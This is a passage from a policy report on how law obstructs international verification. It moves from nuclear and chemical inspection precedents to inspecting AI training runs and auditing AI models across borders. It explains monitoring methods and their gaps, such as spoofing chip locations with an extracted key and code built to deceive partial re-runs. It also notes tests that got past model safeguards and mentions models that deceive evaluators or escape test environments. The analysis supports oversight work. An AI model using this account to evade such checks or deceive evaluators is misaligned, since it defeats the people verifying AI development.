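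A private group reports to its trustees and donors, not to a board of member states as a government inspectorate does. The NRDC was campaigning for a test ban while it collected evidence that a ban could work, so an opponent could reasonably suspect it of choosing convenient sites or playing down bad results. The project reduced this problem by sharing its recordings with university scientists, some of whom had government grants to study them. Anyone who doubted the NRDC's conclusions could repeat the analysis. A visual inspection of a weapons plant would be harder to check this way, because nobody else would have seen what the inspectors saw.

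Private money also weakens Congress's control. If a foundation pays whenever Congress has not provided the money, the administration can carry out a policy that legislators never voted for. This did little harm at Vinca, because few members of Congress opposed removing the uranium from Belgrade. The harm would be greater if a donor paid for inspections in a country with which Congress had deliberately barred cooperation. By contrast, the governments on the board of KEDO, the Korean energy consortium, could explain its spending to their parliaments.

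US law puts some limits on private groups standing in for governments. US agencies generally may not add private gifts to their budgets unless a statute allows it, so a donor often has to pay the foreign institute or an international body directly. The Logan Act of 1799 forbids Americans to negotiate with foreign governments over disputes with the United States unless they have official permission. No court has convicted anyone under the Act, and it did not prevent the NRDC's agreement, but it could still deter a cautious university or foundation.

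### Access that a government can withdraw

All four arrangements depended on the host country's consent. The Soviet leadership let the seismologists in because it wanted to show that a test ban was practical, and it restricted them when it started testing again. A private group is most likely to get access when its host expects to like the results, so that access is weak evidence of what the same host would allow if accused of cheating.

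The objection applies less to the data. A government's motives do not affect how granite carries seismic waves, so the measurements remained useful after the political mood changed. Private bodies are better suited to taking physical measurements than to conducting interviews or searches, where the host controls more of what visitors learn.

The inspectors' own government can also obstruct private projects that stand in for official ones. The US government could not easily stop the NRDC from working in Kazakhstan, but it could keep Soviet scientists away from Nevada by attaching a condition to their visas. A ban on government cooperation does not cover private projects, but immigration rules and export controls still apply because the projects cross borders.

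### Who acts on a violation?

None of the three private bodies could have punished a violation. If the NRDC's instruments had recorded a secret test, the group could have published the evidence and asked governments to respond. IIASA could have said less, because its members would first have had to agree to discuss the matter.

Even the IAEA's enforcement powers are poorly suited to Taiwan, which is not a member. Under the 1971 agreement, the agency's board can call on Taiwan to correct a violation and can then use the penalties in the agency's founding statute. One of these is suspending a member's privileges, which Taiwan does not have. The United States could threaten to withhold fuel and weapons, and the reactor was closed because of that threat.

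Other states cannot always count on American power in this way. The United States had its own reasons to stop Taiwan, since a Taiwanese bomb could have provoked a war with China. It might have tolerated the same research in a country whose programme suited its interests better, and another state relying on the arrangement could have done little about this. A group of third states would be less partial but would take longer to agree on a threat.

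Vinca needed less enforcement because the fresh uranium fuel went to Russia, so nobody had to keep checking that it was still in Belgrade. The spent fuel stayed in Belgrade for eight more years, and the IAEA had to keep inspecting it until the last containers left.

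## How would these restrictions affect verification of an AI training run?

In the autumn of 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks about AI and to warn each other of serious accidents. They did not agree to inspect each other's data centres. Researchers have described in some detail how such inspections could work, and the nuclear, chemical and financial cases suggest which laws would obstruct them.

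### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The talks date from Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that the two leaders also agreed on a channel for AI emergencies.

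In prepared remarks for a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The channel would let either country promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

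Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent as saying afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. But Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, which adds that the two governments still had to settle the details of the emergency channel.

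None of these commitments would reveal the size of a training run. If the governments exchanged testing practices, each would learn how the other examines a finished model, but not how many chips trained it or whether the developer has a larger, undisclosed model. The emergency channel relies on each government to report its own accidents. The dialogue is useful for verification mainly because it gives officials somewhere to negotiate inspections if they ever want them.

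The Treasury seems to lead the American side of the talks, since Bessent has done most of the public explaining. The Wolf Amendment restricts only NASA and OSTP, so it does not stop the Treasury from negotiating or the Commerce Department, which licenses chip exports, from lending experts. The amendment would matter if the White House wanted OSTP's AI specialists to help run inspections after the talks.

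### Declaring the chips

Few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, so Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Each state would list the serial number and location of each of its chips. Inspectors would compare these lists with the manufacturers' sales records and investigate any chip that a company had sold but no state had declared.

The main obstacle is secrecy law. China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval, and China could treat a list of its armed forces' chips as a state secret. American export law keeps companies' licence applications confidential unless the government decides releasing them is in the national interest. An inspectorate comparing American export records with China's declaration might therefore need permission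 from both governments.

The best precedent is the 2022 audit protocol, which allowed American inspectors to read some Chinese records but not copy them. The same arrangement would work for a list of serial numbers, since inspectors only need to match them. However, the threat of delisting, which helped secure the protocol, would not give inspectors access to a military laboratory's records.

Third countries may soon collect some of the same information for their own purposes. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

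A chip could also report its location. It would use a secret digital key to sign replies to messages from servers at known positions. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than about 1,000 kilometres from the server. Replies to several servers would narrow the area without revealing the exact address. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

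### Visiting the data centres

Besides counting chips and installing cameras, visiting inspectors could check a sample of serial numbers and inspect the cables. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a small group of chips can answer users' questions while sending little more than text outside the group. Scher and Thiergart suggest wiring chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The groups could still run a finished model but would be inefficient at training a large one together.

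This method needs only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any of the developer's code. But they would need to enter the building and be able to return, because a technician could reconnect the groups after an inspection.

Inspectors' access would depend on the rules for accepting inspectors and issuing visas. China could refuse American inspectors, as Iran did, and the United States could refuse Chinese ones. Most of the people who have run the largest AI clusters probably work for American or Chinese companies, so refusals by nationality would exclude much of the available expertise. In the United States, showing a Chinese inspector how a company had designed its network might also release controlled technology, which would count as a deemed export.

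The OPCW's arrangements are the best model for both problems because they include a list of inspectors accepted in advance, two-year visas, and an American export exception for what inspectors learn at a site.

### Measuring what the chips do

Counting chips does not show what they are computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the RAND research institute, describes two kinds of device that inspectors could add to existing chips. A network tap would intercept the data that chips exchange, so that inspectors could check it against what the developer had declared. Analogue sensors would record physical quantities such as power use, from which inspectors could estimate how much computing the site had done.

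Inspectors would then account for how the chips' time was used. Suppose an agreement limits training runs to 10²⁵ FLOP, and each chip can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second but uses only 40% of that capacity for useful work. One chip completes about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day, so a run over the limit needs at least 290,000 chip-days. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 3 million chip-days available in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm that 2.8 million of them went to permitted work, the remaining 200,000 are too few for a run over the limit.

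A second data centre with the same gap would change the result, because together the two could have used 400,000 unexplained chip-days to train one model. The first centre could also have reached that total alone over two months. Inspectors would have to add up the gaps across sites and over time, so they would need similar access to every large site.

Export controls are the main legal difficulty. An American company might need a licence to send a network tap to China, and Chinese engineers would want to know exactly how it worked before connecting it to their chips. Explaining the design to them could require another licence. American restrictions on Chinese communications equipment could also keep a Chinese-made tap out of an American data centre.

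Commerce could solve its part of the problem by giving the inspectorate an export exception like the OPCW's. To ease fears of spying, the two sides could build a batch of identical devices, let each country choose some at random to take apart, and install the rest. Commerce would then have to allow the release of much more technical detail than an inspector needs to operate a camera.

### Re-running part of the computation

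The developer could also let inspectors repeat part of the training. During a run, it would save a copy of the model weights at regular intervals and record the code and data used in between. It would give the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy so that they could detect any later changes. The inspectors would choose a few segments of the run at random and repeat each one from its starting weights on a computer that both sides trusted. If the results matched the weights saved at the end of the segment, apart from small rounding differences, the developer's record of that segment would probably be accurate.

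Suppose a developer divides a run of 10²⁶ FLOP into 1,000 segments and falsifies 5% of them. Inspectors who checked 60 random segments would detect the fraud about 95% of the time, because the chance that none of the 60 was falsified is about 0.95⁶⁰, or 5%. They would have to repeat 6% of the training, which would take 7,500 chips about 23 days.

Re-running cannot reveal a model that the developer never declared, so inspectors would still need the bookkeeping. Baker and colleagues also list as unsolved the problem that a developer might design code or data to deceive a partial re-run. Scher and Thiergart call a computing site that both sides trust "a tall order", because the weights, code and data are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

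Those secrets would also have to reach the site legally. China could use its data laws to stop them from leaving the country. In January 2025, the United States introduced an export control on the weights of the most advanced models as part of its AI Diffusion Rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. It has since rescinded that rule, but other American controls might still apply to the code.

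Chemical inspectors already analyse samples on site. Similarly, the trusted computer could be kept inside the inspected country, even in the same building as the original chips, with both sides guarding it, so that the files never cross a border. The inspectorate could also adapt the OPCW's control samples by inserting a few segments with known errors to check that the computer reports them. The weakness, as with the American ban on exporting chemical samples, is that the host government would have far more opportunity than anyone else to tamper with the equipment.

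### A month-long run and a month-long procedure

A training run can finish before the paperwork for an inspection is complete. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and running at 40% utilisation, performs 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. It would complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report runs to the government at that size.

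| Step | Time allowed | 29-day runs completed meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to Congress of an arms-export waiver, as for Syria | 15 days | 0.5 |
| State accepts or refuses an IAEA inspector | 30 days | 1 |
| State issues a visa to an OPCW inspector | 30 days | 1 |
| US agencies decide on an export licence or refer it to the President | 90 days | 3 |

If an inspectorate started when the training run did and completed the last three steps one after another, it would be ready after 150 days. The developer could have finished five such runs by then. Even if the inspectorate did everything in parallel, it would wait 90 days for its instruments. Chips two and a half times as fast would cut the run to under 12 days, but the legal deadlines would stay the same.

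With 10,000 chips, the same computation would take much longer, about 290 days, which leaves time for every step in the table. But a developer that wanted to avoid inspectors could use more chips for a shorter time, or divide the run between linked sites. If it put 5,000 chips in each of 20 data centres, inspectors who could reach one site a day would need most of the run to visit them all.

Before any training run starts, the state must have accepted enough inspectors to replace any it later rejects, and those inspectors must hold long-term visas. Their instruments must be in the country, under seal and with valid licences. Developers must also have agreed to save the weights and records needed for a re-run, because nobody can recreate them accurately afterwards.

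With these records, inspectors could check a run after it ended. That would be enough for an agreement that only required developers to report large runs truthfully. It would be much less useful for a ban, because the forbidden model would already exist and its developer could copy the weights to another site. Enforcing a ban would require continuous monitoring by devices or by inspectors living nearby.

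Inspectors living near the largest data centres would not need new visas for each training run. There is a precedent in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let the United States and the Soviet Union each keep up to 30 inspectors beside one of the other's missile plants, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. For 13 years, they watched what left through the gates. However, a few dozen people could hardly cover every data centre large enough to contribute to a training run.

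### Can visits replace missing technology?

Scher and Thiergart's claim that physical access can often substitute for immature technology is convincing for chip counts and slow connections, because inspectors can check something visible and the equipment already exists.

The claim is weaker when inspectors need to know what the chips are computing. An inspector cannot tell by looking at the servers whether they are training a new model or running an old one. Power use might give a clue, but Scher and Thiergart expect that a government determined to cheat could often disguise it. Inspectors would learn more from the code, but developers would be even more reluctant to show them the code than the building.

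Interviews require no new technology either. Baker and colleagues list them among six ways to verify an agreement, along with whistleblower programmes, national intelligence, network taps, analogue sensors and security features inside chips. They think whistleblowing and interviews could start soonest, but cannot say how well either would work. A government could limit a secret run to a few loyal employees and use its secrecy laws to prosecute anyone else who spoke to foreigners. The PCAOB's right to interview anyone involved in an audit is a useful model for declared training runs, but would be little help in finding the staff of a secret one.

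The laws in the earlier cases also restricted physical access the most. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political support for an agreement, which would mean governments could change most of those laws. Without that support, visits would fail along with everything else. The IAEA, for example, could not have entered Iran's bombed sites without Tehran's permission, even with new instruments.

Relying on visits would therefore make sense at the start of an agreement, when governments want it to succeed and better instruments are not ready. It would be a poor plan for later years, when a government might change its mind about the agreement. National intelligence is the only one of the six methods that does not need the inspected state's consent, but a government that uses it to accuse another may have to reveal its sources or ask other countries to trust it.

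### Can devices replace visitors?

Monitoring devices could keep operating during diplomatic disputes over visas. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one type of secure processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. The processor would sit beside the chip, compare the contents of the chip's memory with the declared work, and destroy the chip if someone tampered with the enclosure. Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that many of the devices they described had not yet been built or thoroughly tested.

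Even a finished device would need people to install it, repair it and confirm that it is still attached to the right chip. If the inspectorate has to apply for a licence for each replacement part, a broken sensor could leave a site unmonitored for up to three months, long enough for three training runs in the example above.

Security features inside the chips would avoid the installation problem, but the government using the chips must then trust their manufacturer. In May 2025 members of both US parties proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to be able to confirm their location. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, to explain the alleged security risks of its H20 chip. The regulator referred to American calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any hidden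 means of access.

China had a commercial reason to object, because doubts about Nvidia would help Chinese chipmakers. But the security concern was also reasonable, because the proposed feature would have reported to a foreign manufacturer or government to enforce American export controls, and China would have received nothing in return.

A treaty could make the same feature more acceptable by requiring it in both countries' chips and sending the location data to a joint body. China could test the feature before installing it and would receive equivalent information about American chips. Baker and colleagues also suggest that no single party should be able to use verification equipment to enforce the rules. For example, a chip might shut down only if several governments agreed.

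American export controls make a shared feature harder to introduce. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The fewer American chips China has, the more of its training will run on Chinese chips, which would need a version of the feature that Americans could examine and trust. But Scher and Thiergart point out that if export controls keep most AI chips in a few countries, fewer governments have to join the agreement.

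Visits and devices would work best together. Inspectors could install and check the devices, which would keep recording when inspectors could not travel.

### The November 2026 rule on remote computing

In the same week as the Shenzhen summit, the United States added a restriction that bears on verification sites. It had long controlled exports of advanced chips to China and to Chinese companies elsewhere, but Chinese companies could rent computing power from data centres in other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, had once advised that renting out computing power fell outside its regulations because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this guidance as widely cited.

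The new rule, which BIS released on 16 November, applies to data centres anywhere in the world that use advanced chips subject to American controls. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will give a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This metric combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA, which credits the figure to the news site TechCrunch.

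At the speed used in the example above, 750 chips would need more than ten years to complete 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule therefore covers rentals far smaller than those needed for the largest training runs. It also counts the total number of chips across linked data centres that share computing work, so a company cannot avoid the limit by renting 700 chips in each of several centres. An inspectorate would need a similar provision to cover training runs split across sites.

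The rule can also affect chips that a data centre already owns. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a centre must obtain a licence before it begins offering this kind of access, and centres already above the limit have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get one. If the rule took effect on 19 November as planned, that deadline is 17 February 2027. A licence is also needed if the remote computing is used to train or supply models for the restricted entities.

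Suppliers must ask whether a data centre's customers have Chinese owners, and should treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The resulting records could help inspectors learn who is using large amounts of computing power abroad. But companies will collect them for the US government, so China is unlikely to accept them as neutral evidence.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought Congress would have to give it the power to limit remote computing. A court could strike down the limit if it decided that existing law does not grant that power. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and could still change it.

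BIS says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government. If the Treasury also leads the AI dialogue, the officials who negotiated a verification site would be well placed to request an exception for it. Chinese negotiators could also use the Treasury's dual role to ask for weaker chip controls in return for inspections. In the week of the summit, China's Commerce Ministry had already threatened countermeasures against the American restrictions.

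### Where could a shared verification site go?

If the two governments wanted to re-run parts of each other's training on computers in a third country, Hong Kong would be a poor choice, even though it worked well for the audit inspections. American export controls treat it as part of China and would restrict the necessary chips.

Singapore would be convenient for both sides, but the new rule requires licences to send advanced chips there or to Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. BIS considers these countries more likely than most to let chips reach restricted users. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, so an American cloud company could perhaps own the machines. China would then have to send its developers' secrets to an American company's computer, and would probably insist on controlling access to the room where it is kept.

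Austria is not among the five countries. It hosts the IAEA and has accommodated rival governments before, at the research institute near Vienna. The worldwide limit on access by Chinese companies would still apply there, so the inspectorate would have to decide carefully who could use the computers.

The safest arrangement under the rule would probably be to let only the inspectorate's staff do the computing. An intergovernmental body based in Vienna is not a company headquartered in China, even if China is a member. A Chinese developer would deliver its files and receive a report on whether the results matched, and the site would then delete the weights to avoid supplying anyone with a model. A cautious supplier might still want confirmation from BIS, because the rule also covers indirect access and computing done "for" a restricted company.

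If Chinese developers did operate the machines, the site would have to stay below the limit or get a licence. Checking the 60 segments in the earlier example would take 750 chips about 230 days, compared with 23 days for 7,500. A site small enough to avoid the licence would take eight times as long to check the run as the developer took to complete it. Inspectors could ask the developer to save copies of the weights more often, which would shorten each segment and reduce the work, but the developer would have to store many more files.

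Many Chinese training runs may use Chinese chips, such as Huawei's Ascend. Because different chips can round numbers differently, the site might need Ascend chips to repeat those runs accurately. But in May 2025, BIS warned that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world "risks violating" American export rules, according to Mondaq. The warning could deter American engineers and companies from helping to run the site, even if it were in Austria and belonged to an international inspectorate.

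BIS could deal with most of these problems by writing an exception for verification. According to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), the November rule already has an exception for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos to users, as long as companies report that they are using it. An exception for a verification site could also require reports, and would have to cover the chips, their remote use, the training of staff and any Chinese hardware. China would need to make a matching exception to its data laws, because an American licence for the computers would be of little use if Chinese developers could not legally send the site anything to check.

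## How do they affect AI safety audits across borders?

In September 2025 an American government office published an assessment of three AI models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. It could do this without DeepSeek's cooperation because the company had made the models' weights public. A Chinese office could not do the same with the leading American models, whose developers keep the weights secret. The first limit on what a foreign auditor can examine is how much access the developer gives, and different laws apply to each level of access.

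### Four levels of access

At the lowest level of access, an auditor uses the model over the internet, as any customer does. She can ask thousands of questions. But if the model returns a refusal when asked how to make a nerve agent, she cannot tell whether it is incapable of answering or a filter blocked the answer.

For a safety test, a developer can turn off a model's filters or supply a version that it has not trained to refuse. Anthropic and OpenAI, both American developers, tested each other's models in 2025 through special access with relaxed filters, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access soon afterwards in a dispute over its terms of use, which both companies said was unrelated to the tests.

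An auditor who holds the weights can run the model on her own computers, where the developer cannot see her questions, alter the model or cut off her access. She can also retrain it to test how easily a criminal could remove its safeguards. But to learn how the developer trained the model or which warnings it ignored, she has to work inside the company, read its records and talk to its staff.

| Level of access | What it adds | What can stop a foreign auditor |
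|---|---|---|
| Use over the internet | How the model and its filters respond | The developer's bans on certain users; sanctions |
| Safeguards off | What the model could do if someone defeated the filters | Refusal by the developer; controls on weapons information |
| Holding the weights | Private, repeatable tests and retraining | Export controls and trade secrecy, unless the weights are public |
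| Working inside the developer | Training, incidents and decisions | Visas, deemed exports, data and secrecy laws, confidentiality contracts |

An auditor can have one of the higher levels of access without the others. The American office had DeepSeek's weights but never went inside the company. Evaluators now working inside Anthropic may not see how its models are built.

### Britain tests by agreement

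The UK AI Security Institute, part of Britain's science ministry, has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it asks developers, and the large American ones have agreed. In November 2024 it published the results of its first joint test with its American counterpart, on an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model completed 90% of the hacking tasks set at a non-expert level and 36% of those at apprentice level, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. The testers also got it to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked.

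In 2025 OpenAI gave the British testers versions of its models with some safeguards removed. It also showed them the reasoning one of its monitoring systems wrote when deciding whether to block a user. This access let the testers look for gaps in the monitoring directly instead of guessing at them from refusals.

The institute does not normally receive weights, training data or code, and the developer decides when testing starts and how long it lasts. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* quotes Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, as saying evaluators know that their privileged access "comes at a cost". A government institute is less vulnerable to pressure from developers than a small firm because it does not rely on evaluation contracts for income, but a developer could still exclude it from the next test.

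American policy could also delay British testers' access to new models. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes an executive order of 2 June 2026 that told agencies to design a voluntary scheme for early government access. Developers could give the US government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners". If a developer treats the British institute as one of those partners, the institute may get the model up to a month after the US government does, leaving less time to test it before release.

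### The United States tests what China publishes

The American office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. CAISI tested the DeepSeek models under President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan, which called for federal evaluations of foreign AI systems, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. CAISI compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* concluded that the DeepSeek models lagged behind in performance, cost and security.

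Because CAISI had the weights of DeepSeek's V3.1, it could check whether political bias came from the model itself or from a filter on DeepSeek's website, which an ordinary customer could not do. The model repeated misleading Chinese government talking points in 12% of its answers in Chinese and 5% of those in English, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* points out that the model was running locally, so the bias seems to be in the weights.

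CAISI has since tested several other Chinese models in the same way. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put that model about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. Its assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, found that the model would help users develop ways to break into computers. But NIST cautioned that people who run the model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards do in a test. The same caution applies to every model with public weights.

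These evaluations do not show how the Chinese companies trained their models, what dangers they found in the process, or what they have not yet released. The unreleased models may be the most important to examine. The method also depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish, and they could stop at any time. A bill in Congress, the CHINA FIREWALL Act, would bar Chinese models with public weights from government devices, so CAISI would need an exemption to keep testing them.

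CAISI is not a neutral body, as NIST lists among its duties guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A Chinese official could fairly ask whether it would publish a result favourable to DeepSeek. But anyone with enough computers can download the same DeepSeek weights and repeat the tests, just as university scientists could re-analyse the Natural Resources Defense Council's recordings from Kazakhstan.

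### The European Union can compel access

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose AI models. The Act applies to any company that puts such a model on the European market, wherever its offices are. The Commission therefore needs no agreement with the developer or its government to enforce the Act.

The European Commission can evaluate an AI model if the documents it has requested do not show whether the company is complying, or if it wants to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, over the internet or by other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

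The Commission does not appear to have published an evaluation under this power yet. Evaluators will probably work from Europe, because the article on evaluations has no provision on entering a developer's premises. The Act also largely excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is a weak basis for examining a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

Like the American audit regulator in Hong Kong, the Commission can make inspection a condition of market access. This leverage works best on companies with European revenue. A Chinese developer that posts its weights online and earns nothing in Europe would lose little by ignoring a fine, and Europeans could still download the model. An American company has far more to lose, though its government may take its side.

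### Do US export controls reach an unpublished model?

American export rules do not apply to published software and technology, so anyone may send published model weights abroad. Since the government rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, unpublished weights probably fall into the residual category for items not on any control list. A company can usually send such items to Britain or Belgium without a licence.

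Even for items in the residual category, a developer needs a licence to send them to organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Z.ai has been on that list since January 2025, under its former name Zhipu, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence was added two months later. The academy runs one of China's best-known projects for testing AI models. If Washington and Beijing ever agreed to examine each other's models, the academy would be one of the most obvious Chinese candidates to do the testing, but an American company would need a licence to send it model weights.

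For auditors in friendly countries, the main obstacle to holding model weights is commercial, because every extra copy increases the risk of theft. Belfield (2024) noted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no developer then met the third of RAND's five security levels, which would stop most criminal groups but not the most capable states. A developer that cannot fully protect its weights itself has good reason not to send them to an auditor with a smaller security budget.

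Tests with the safeguards off may produce answers that are themselves subject to export controls. For example, a British tester might ask an American model how to grow a dangerous pathogen and get a useful, unpublished method. Export rules cover some know-how of this kind, so the developer may have exported it by letting the model answer. Most answers will repeat public information, but the tester cannot know beforehand which ones will not.

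Auditing what a model knows about nuclear weapons is even harder, because American law treats much information about their design as secret from the moment anyone produces it. A tester without access to that information cannot tell whether the model's answer is right. MeriTalk reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wants mandatory government reviews, argues that outside testing organisations lack the necessary security clearances. The United States shares nuclear weapons information with Britain under a 1958 agreement, so a cleared British official might be able to judge an answer that a private auditor in California could not legally see.

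### Bans that the developers impose themselves

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than half owned by firms from China or other countries it does not support, even if they operate elsewhere. A Chinese-owned evaluator in Singapore therefore lacks permission to run even simple tests on Anthropic's models. OpenAI also blocks access from China.

No statute requires a ban this broad, so Anthropic could exempt an evaluator by changing a contract. But the reasons for the ban would remain. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to stop competitors from using one model's outputs to train another, and thousands of test questions from a Chinese organisation could look much like an attempt to do that.

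Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has also restricted contracts that would give Chinese-controlled firms access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive personal data. An auditor might need that access to search training data or users' conversations. The rule permits some such contracts under strict security requirements, so a Chinese-owned firm could perhaps do the audit if the developer first removed personal details from any data the firm would see.

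### What Chinese law allows

Under rules in force since 2023, Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms of a company that offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, a legal right that American regulators lack. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Indian Express that companies' duties under the rules depend on providing a service, so a developer that only posts its model's weights for download may not clearly fall under them.

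China has also recognised some of the risks that worry American developers. A national standards committee's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 mentions models that deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, and asks developers to check safety during training. But the framework is only guidance. Zhao said it gives independent evaluators no right to continuing access, and neither do the binding rules. A Chinese evaluator can work inside a laboratory if the developer invites her, but she has no legal remedy if the developer later withdraws access.

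A foreign evaluator faces several other Chinese laws. A company must pass a government security review before it sends "important data" abroad, and regulators can classify training data as important. China's technology export controls cover some AI techniques, including methods of recommending content to users. The state secrets law could apply to any work for the government or the armed forces. DeepSeek's releases show that these laws do not prevent a company from publishing weights when the authorities approve or do not object. The laws would matter more for the unpublished data and code that an auditor needs to examine at the developer.

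Interviews in China could be dangerous. In 2023 China widened its counter-espionage law to cover documents and data "related to national security and interests", a phrase that gives officials much discretion. That March, police raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American firm that checks companies' backgrounds for investors, and detained five Chinese employees. The city's statistics bureau later fined the firm about $1.5 million for carrying out surveys for foreigners without approval. An AI auditor who questioned engineers about a military customer would be doing similar work on a more sensitive subject.

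The threat of delisting from US exchanges, which helped produce the Hong Kong protocol, would not apply to Zhipu and MiniMax, two of China's main AI developers, because they listed their shares in Hong Kong.

### Could an embedded evaluator be a foreigner?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic. He compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Neither company appears to have published a rule about the evaluators' nationality.

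Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator suggests that foreign ownership does not disqualify a company. Faculty, which will lead the work, is a British company owned by Accenture, a consulting group legally based in Ireland. Accenture emphasises Faculty's experience with governments, defence and Britain's health service. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report.

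Six employees of METR, a Californian non-profit that measures what AI models can do, use Anthropic's hardware and office space and have roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture (their internal design). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may criticise these redactions in public as long as it does not reveal what they hide.

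Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the access but argued that it falls short of what the company promised.

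Withholding a model's architecture from evaluators makes it easier to admit foreign ones. The architecture is the kind of technical detail that the government would be most likely to control if it tightened its export rules, and an evaluator who never sees it cannot release it to anyone. Anthropic's own reason for withholding it is that evaluators may also work for its competitors, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports.

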